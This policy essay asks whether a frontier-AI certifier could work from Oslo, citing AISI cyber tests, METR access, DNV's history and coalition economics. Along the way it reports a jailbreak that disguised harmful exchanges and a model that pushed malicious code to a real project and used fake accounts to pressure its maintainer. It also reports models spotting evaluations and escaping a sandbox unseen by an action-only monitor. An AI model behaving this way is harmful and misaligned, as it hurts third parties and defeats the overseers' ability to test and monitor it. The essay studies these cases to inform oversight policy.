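The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body set up in 2023, is the nearest equivalent to a foreign surveyor of frontier models. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. AISI does not certify models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

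On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

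AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore shows what an attacker might do after getting round the safeguards, but gives little evidence of what an ordinary user could do. To run it, AISI needed a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet on sale, with its safeguards disabled. AAL-1 calls for this kind of access, and AISI, a government body from outside the United States, obtained it.

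The result also shows how quickly a tester's competence can go out of date. AISI had expected the network to last much longer as a test. Now that the newest models beat it every time, it can no longer show whether the next one is more dangerous. A harder test may still show this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private testing firm founded in Israel, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one of the firm's test suites and none in the hardest category, "Elite". A certifier would have to keep building tests like these faster than developers improve their models.

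It is harder to tell whether AISI's tests change what developers do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks after AISI finished testing it, and rated its cyber risk "Critical", the highest level, at launch. AISI agreed with the rating, so the test may only have confirmed what OpenAI already believed.

Better evidence that outside testers can steer a developer comes from 2025. That September, Anthropic announced that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the model's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that one trick. This shows that a foreign tester with no power to refuse approval can get a developer to change its product, at least when the developer has invited the test and doesn't have to give up a launch to make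 the fix.

Safeguards have also improved more widely. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The figure doesn't show how much of this improvement came from AISI's work and how much the companies would have made anyway.

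Testing dangerous models is itself risky. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

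AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran before resuming most of its work around the end of September. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own security experts, helped. A private firm in Oslo might not have such help, and it could face claims for harm caused by its tests as well as by its certificates.

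### Models that recognise a test

In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's newer models can also often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

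To see how much this could matter, suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, the certifier sees the forbidden action only in a tenth of the remaining 4%, or 0.4% of all tests. The true rate is 25 times higher. More generally, if the model recognises a share *a* of the tests, the certifier underestimates the rate by a factor of

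1 / (1 − a)

The factor is 2 when the model recognises half the tests and 50 when it recognises 98% of them. Making tests slightly more realistic therefore helps a great deal if the model currently recognises nearly all of them.

This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic analysis that linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

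A model that believes nothing is real may also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A cautious certifier would therefore give full weight to bad results and less weight to good ones.

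That rule would make it hard for a developer to prove that it had fixed a problem. Later models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Ship surveyors routinely confirm that the repairs they asked for have been made, but a certifier can't do this for an AI model if Anthropic and AISI cannot settle their disagreement.

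Car regulators met a simpler version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. The equivalent for AI is examining records of real use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use. An outside certifier would need access to those records, and AAL-1 does not provide it.

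Monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One of these is that models write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

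The same report describes a test in which models tried to get out of a weakly protected sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, but when it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. This kind of monitoring still catches a good deal, but a certifier could not rely on it.

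### Two Norwegian examples

Norway has people competent to test AI, but they have had less access to frontier models than AISI has. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, tested 21 language models in Norwegian settings such as child welfare and online banking identification. Simula's *State of AI in Norway. "Evaluation is what makes us robust"* explains the method. One model plays a user who makes a realistic request and keeps pushing over several turns, and a second model scores the conversation. The centre ran each test ten times per model.

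Even the strongest open-weight model (one that anybody can download) failed critically in about one in five responses under sustained pressure. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently insisted on something false, 85–92% of responses were critical failures. Models often answered correctly at first but failed later, so a test with only one question would have made them look safer than they were.

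These tests did not require developers to share any secrets, and a hospital can repeat them on its own computers. But 15 of the models were Norwegian adaptations of Google's Gemma 3, which is far from the frontier. The scores also only compare models with one another, so they cannot show that any model is safe enough to certify.

For frontier models, the centre reviewed the system cards, or published safety reports, of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and concluded that nobody should treat them as independent assurance. Published reports can also leave out detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 described the speed-up from AI in its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Neither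 version was false, but only someone with access to the private one could see how close to twofold the company thought the speed-up was.

DNV has the opposite problem, since it has long experience of certification but mostly in other fields. Its paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (DNV, 2026), which covers AI in safety-critical industrial processes, recommends modelling the whole system (including its users), breaking complex risks into manageable parts, linking each safety claim to evidence, and continuing the assessment for as long as the system is in use.

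Much of this would transfer to frontier models. A safety case links claims to evidence, and AAL-2 auditors would check most or all of a developer's safety case. DNV's view that a single check is not enough also matches what *Frontier AI auditing* says about drift.

DNV would find it harder to break a general-purpose model's risk into parts. If AI controls a ship's engine, DNV can list the conditions the system will meet and require a safe fallback for each. It cannot write such a list for a general-purpose model, because users find new purposes for the model and some try to make it do harm. The model's skill at writing software also helps make it good at hacking, so an engineer cannot isolate the dangerous part. DNV would have to hire or work with people who know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities and how to tell when it recognises a test. DNV's own experience would be more useful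 for checking how the organisation around the model is run, including who can override a safeguard.

### Working inside the developer

The deepest outside access so far has gone to an American organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models.

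Under the earlier terms, METR had much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to block the review, though it removed nothing from it.

In METR's first assessment after the change, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Better access could not have resolved that uncertainty, since Anthropic's own staff shared it.

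Redaction is less of a problem for a certificate than for a research report. A charterer relies on class without reading the thickness measurements, and a bank could rely on an AI certificate in the same way. But someone other than the developer must still be able to check the certifier's work. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes that an oversight body receive the full reports at AAL-3. A similar body would be useful at lower levels.

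### Security, foreign staff and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and a certifier that worked for several developers would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Developers may also worry that an assessor will pass one developer's methods to another, even by accident.

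American export rules are an extra obstacle for a foreign certifier. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. *Frontier AI auditing* warns that such controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing some of the information an audit needs. A Norwegian engineer working in the developer's San Francisco office could therefore need a licence to read certain files.

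How much this matters depends on what the US government controls and on the certifier's home country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted companies from 18 allies, including Norway but not Singapore. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but a later government could issue a similar one.

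Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because even the questions for a good test may be classified. An Oslo firm would probably have to leave those tests to American officials or to a subcontractor with security clearance. AISI's success does not show that the firm would get the same trust, since AISI is part of the government of a close American intelligence partner.

Staff are likely to cost more than computing. Constantin reports a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, AISI's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in model usage, far less than five months of work by the people who built the network. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 a year per member of staff. At that rate, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would pay for six people for a little over four months, and keeping six people inside a developer all year would cost about $2.8 million.

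A frontier developer could easily afford those fees, but the certifier would have to compete with it for the same experts. Developers can offer their own shares on top of a salary. A certifier can't offer shares in its clients, because Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Paying Norwegian salaries would let the certifier hire more people for the same fee, but might not attract those who could work in San Francisco.

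### Testing from Oslo

Secure remote access could avoid some of these difficulties. The developer would put the model in a protected computing environment, and the Oslo firm would run its tests there without being able to copy the weights. The developer would not see the test questions, so it could not train the next model to pass them. *Frontier AI auditing* reports that Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

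Remote testing suits questions that a fixed procedure can answer, but it is much less useful for learning whether managers ignored a warning or whether the company left a riskier model out of the test environment. For that, the certifier needs to read internal records and talk to staff, who might mention something it had not thought to ask about. But inspectors who work beside a developer's staff every day may adopt the developer's view, so the certifier should rotate them.

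The Oslo firm could combine the two approaches. It could keep its test questions and most of its analysts in Norway, and station a few people with the necessary permissions in San Francisco to read records and interview staff. But those few people might not be allowed to share the most important evidence with their colleagues. The managers in Oslo would then have to sign or refuse a certificate based on evidence they had never seen.

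## What a base in a smaller state adds and costs

A certifier in New York would not need a signature from managers abroad who are not allowed to read the evidence, so a base in Oslo needs some advantage to make up for this. If two certifiers, one in each city, had the same staff, methods, funding and clients, and the Oslo firm got developers to change more, the reason would have to be something about Norway.

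The case for basing a certifier in Norway or a similar country is that such a country is neutral between the United States and China, has no national champion to protect, has a reputation for honest administration, and is free to specialise.

### Neutrality between the United States and China

The Chinese and US governments would each probably reject a verdict on their own country's models from a firm based in the other. If the two countries ever agreed to limit what their developers build, somebody would have to check that both kept the agreement. A firm from a country that neither regards as a rival might be allowed into laboratories in both.

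But the obvious candidates are not very neutral. Norway belongs to NATO and announced in May 2026 that it was joining Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI (Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Semafor's *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* describes the group's aim as countering China. Singapore had signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025 (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025). The EU followed in June 2026, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August.

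The declaration is not binding, and nothing in its stated purpose stops a Singaporean firm from testing a Chinese model. But a Chinese official deciding whether to let a Norwegian engineer read a developer's internal records would probably consider Norway's alliances.

Chatham House, a London think tank, considers Singapore and Japan well placed to hedge by combining AI from several powers without depending on any one. It warns that hedging can make all of those powers suspicious.

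Ship classification works without neutral certifiers. The largest classification society is American, and the EU recognises the Chinese one. But an AI certifier might learn how to build a better model, whereas a surveyor who measures a hull learns few secrets. Neutrality would therefore be more valuable in AI than in shipping, and harder to establish. It would matter mainly for checking an agreement between the United States and China. A bank in Singapore buying an American model, for example, has no particular need for a neutral certifier.

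### No national champion

The American government has a reason to protect American developers from bad news, because it wants them to stay ahead of China's, whereas a Norwegian minister has no domestic developer to protect.

The minister does have Norwegian users to think about. In November 2026, Nordic and Baltic ministers declared that their region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure, according to the Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). If Norwegian hospitals depended on an American model, the health minister would not welcome a report that the model was unsafe.

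Canada and France have a different problem, because their own AI companies, Cohere and Mistral, could gain customers if OpenAI failed an assessment. A Canadian certifier with good grounds for refusing OpenAI a certificate could still look as if it were helping Cohere.

### A reputation for honest administration

Eirik Mofoss, who runs the Norwegian think tank Langsikt, argues in the Association of Nordic Engineers' *Can we still shape the future of AI?* that high institutional trust and strong governance give the Nordic countries an advantage. He thinks they could develop common standards even if none of them can build a frontier laboratory alone. A buyer who knew nothing else about an Oslo certifier might trust it a little more because it was Norwegian.

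However, the reputation belongs to the Norwegian state, and the certifier is a private firm. In shipping, the home country's reputation seems to matter less than the classification society's own work. European port inspectors blame ABS, an American society, for detentions about as rarely as they blame DNV. DNV's Norwegian origin also didn't persuade insurers in South America and the West Indies to accept its first certificates.

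Honest administration helps more when the state itself has to act. Norwegian officials would supervise the certifier, and Norwegian courts might hear claims from people harmed by a model the certifier had approved. A country where companies could influence the officials or the courts would be a poor base, even if the certifier's staff were honest.

### Freedom to specialise

Chatham House advises countries that follow this path to concentrate their investment on one or two niches where they can become indispensable. Its main example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Norway could similarly fund a centre dedicated to testing whether models can break into industrial control systems.

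The comparison with ASML fails in one important respect, because chipmakers need ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips, while a developer can release a model without a certificate. Being the best in the world at one kind of test would make a certifier useful to developers without giving it any power over them.

A foreign company can also buy a successful specialist. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain, and recommends that governments keep the power to block such deals. DNV has some protection because it became a foundation in 1978, and a foundation has no shareholders who could sell it. A government that helped to set up an AI certifier could require the same legal form.

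### The fleets behind the early societies

Lloyd's Register and DNV both started with a large fleet at home. Historians estimate that English owners had about half a million tons of shipping in the early 1760s, just after London underwriters founded Lloyd's Register. By 1914 British owners had about two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage.

Norway had a small population but a large merchant fleet. In the late 1870s it had fewer than two million people and about 6% of the world's merchant shipping. According to Hansa, its fleet was the third largest in the world in the 1880s. Most of the ships DNV classed were still Norwegian in the 1950s.

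For most of its first century, DNV was a classification society in a leading shipping nation, and it certified that nation's ships. The closest equivalent in AI would be an American certifier that assesses American models. DNV's early history is therefore weak evidence that a country with no leading AI developer could produce a certifier that leading developers listen to.

### How DNV won foreign clients

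DNV's later history is a closer parallel, because between 1970 and 1975 foreigners came to own most of the fleet it classed. Hansa describes several changes that came before this shift.

DNV began by appointing surveyors abroad and working out rules similar to those of Lloyd's Register. In the first half of the twentieth century, it tried to be even more conservative than Lloyd's to improve its reputation. Hansa suggests that this caution drove away Norwegian owners. That may explain why DNV classed only about half of Norway's tonnage between the wars, while Germanischer Lloyd classed 90% of Germany's.

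In 1951 a new managing director, Georg Vedeler, introduced a more theoretical approach to ship design, and DNV opened a research department. Until then, most societies had based their rules on experience with earlier ships. That experience was less useful for supertankers, which were far bigger than anything the societies had classed, and Hansa calls DNV's research a prerequisite for building them. The timing suggests that research helped DNV attract foreign owners, although Hansa doesn't show that it was the main reason they chose DNV.

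Nobody has long experience of certifying frontier models, so a new certifier in Oslo with excellent researchers could compete with much older firms, as DNV did when ships outgrew the old rules.

But Norwegian industry continued to help DNV. DNV began offering services to the offshore oil business in 1970, when Norway was starting to develop its own fields. Germanischer Lloyd failed to get established in offshore work because Germany had so little of it, and the ships it classed remained mostly German into the 1980s. Norwegian companies still controlled about 8% of the world fleet in 2001. DNV also gained many of its present clients through its 2013 merger with Germanischer Lloyd, rather than winning them one by one.

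DNV had existed for more than a century before most of the ships it classed were foreign. An AI certifier would need to expand abroad much faster. It could start with the AI systems that Norwegian ships, oil platforms and hospitals already use, but success there would not by itself give it access to a developer in San Francisco.

### How much of the market a coalition needs

A smaller state could give a certifier influence by barring its companies from buying uncertified models. Whether a developer would care depends on how much it sells there.

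Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, spread evenly over the year, and getting a certificate would delay the worldwide release of its next model by six weeks. If the developer lost a tenth of its revenue during those weeks, the delay would cost it $50 billion × 6/52 × 10%, or about $580 million. These figures and the market shares in the table are all assumptions.

| Who demands the certificate | Share of the developer's revenue | Yearly revenue at stake | How long a ban must last to cost more than the delay |
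|---|---|---|---|
| One smaller state | 0.5% | $250 million | More than two years |
| A coalition | 15% | $7.5 billion | About four weeks |

The developer would leave the single country for a year to avoid the delay, but would accept the delay rather than lose the coalition for that long. It would do so even if it thought the coalition's threat was probably a bluff, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $7.5 billion is an expected loss of $750 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

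But the ban would also hurt companies in the coalition's own countries, which would have to do without the newest model while their competitors used it. If the developer expected those companies to force their governments to give in within a month, it could simply wait.

The developer could also release the model on time everywhere else and make only the coalition wait. On the same assumptions, it would lose a tenth of its revenue from the coalition for six weeks, or about $87 million. The coalition would get a certified model six weeks late, and everyone else would already be using the uncertified one. People outside the coalition would benefit only if the certifier required changes that the developer then kept in every version. The coalition could try to prevent early release elsewhere by refusing any model released before certification, but its companies would find a permanent refusal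 much harder to accept than a six-week delay.

### What smaller states are doing

Norway has been the most active. In September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal signed by leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

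The appeal is not binding. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, describes it as a promise to want rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Norway plans to follow up on the appeal in 2027, when it will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy and make frontier AI safety its main priority. It has not said that it will set up or license a certifier.

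Singapore, which also signed the appeal, has more practical experience. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and its media regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They then launched a sandbox where more organisations could work with testers. The testers in the pilot examined applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical records, rather than the frontier models underneath. The programme is creating a market for testing firms in Singapore, but those firms are not yet learning to assess frontier models like OpenAI's.

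Much of the discussion in Canada is about forming a coalition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 argued that countries such as Canada should jointly create an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another participant had heard from people at leading American developers who wanted these countries to step in because they did not trust their own government. Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

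The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further than the September appeal in that developers also signed it. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Norway, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks.

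The developers' commitment to outside evaluation is weaker than the September appeal asked for. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A developer that already invites outside testers can keep this promise without changing anything. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

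In another passage, which could be more useful to a certifier, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. If Norway recognised an Oslo certifier's standard, the Norwegian government could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to keep this commitment. The companies could ignore the request without breaking any law, but they would have to explain publicly why they did.

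### Washington's order of June 2026

Sceptics reply that the American government can decide these matters alone. BetaKit points out that the United States can halt a model's release, as it had just done with Anthropic, and might set the standard before smaller states do.

That describes the government's power fairly well but gets the order wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Fable 5 was also already on sale,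 so this was closer to a recall than to a halted release.

Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington can set a standard alone. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which the company understood to be a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. It had an interest in playing down the problem, but other developers could not have learned from such a letter what to fix. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses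 caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

The order is still a problem for a certifier in Oslo. Before the launch, British government testers and several private firms had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the US government acted anyway. Norwegian engineers partway through an assessment would have lost access to both models that evening, even if they were working in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A New York certifier with American staff would have lost access too, but only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

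The difference could be greater next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the US government could shut out foreign certifiers without inconveniencing American customers, which would make a similar order easier to issue. The exclusion need not last, however, since the UK's AI Security Institute was running tests on Mythos 5 again in July.

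### If states compete to host certifiers

If Norway licenses a strict certifier and another country licenses firms that do little testing, developers that want an easy certificate will go to the second country. Norway may then relax its own requirements to keep its certifier in business, much as open ship registers compete for owners.

In 1890 Rudolf Ulrich, an executive at Germanischer Lloyd, made a similar prediction about classification societies. Hansa quotes his letter to a Norwegian shipbroker, in which he argued that the weaker of two competing societies would relax its building rules to avoid losing business. Ulrich wanted DNV to join a common register, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. DNV refused and, contrary to his prediction, later accepted the loss of some Norwegian ships to gain a reputation for caution. This could work because insurers and charterers cared which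 society had classed a ship, but few buyers of AI today could tell a strict certifier from a lenient one.

A state would gain little directly from hosting an AI certifier. If the firm carried out twelve assessments a year at $5 million each and kept 10% of the fees as profit, Norway would collect about $1.3 million a year at its 22% corporate tax rate. Even with staff income tax added, this would be trivial for Norway. The greater danger is that a government would offer lenient certification to win something bigger from a developer, such as a data centre or early access to its models.

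A coalition could prevent much of this if its members agreed to the following rules before they accepted one another's certificates.

| How a host could undercut the others | What the members would have to agree |
|---|---|
| License a firm that has too few experts or sees too little of the model | Minimum requirements for staff, independence and access, with inspectors from other members checking them |
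| Let developers escape a strict certifier's findings by switching | The new certifier must obtain its predecessor's unresolved findings |
| Protect its certifiers from lawsuits | Minimum insurance, and consent to claims in the country where the harm occurs |
| Keep embarrassing results secret | Publication in a common format, except for details that would help an attacker |
| Veto any action against its own certifier | A majority of the other members can stop accepting the certifier's work |

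The Paris Call partly covers publication, since its signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standardised format, except where the findings are sensitive. It also recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders. It has no rules on switching certifiers or on what happens when a host state fails to supervise one. The last rule in the table would probably be the hardest to agree on, because each government would have to let others reject a firm it had licensed.

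The coalition would also have to refuse certificates from countries outside it. Otherwise a lenient certifier could move to a country that had not joined.

Chatham House expects small groups of countries to coordinate more easily than large ones, and the eight Nordic and Baltic countries already work together on digital policy. They produce roughly 2% of the world's economic output. If they also supplied 2% of the developer's $50 billion in revenue, a ban would put $1 billion a year at risk and would have to last about seven months to cost the developer more than a six-week delay would. A larger coalition could enforce its rules with a much shorter ban, but it would include more governments that might want to host a lenient certifier.
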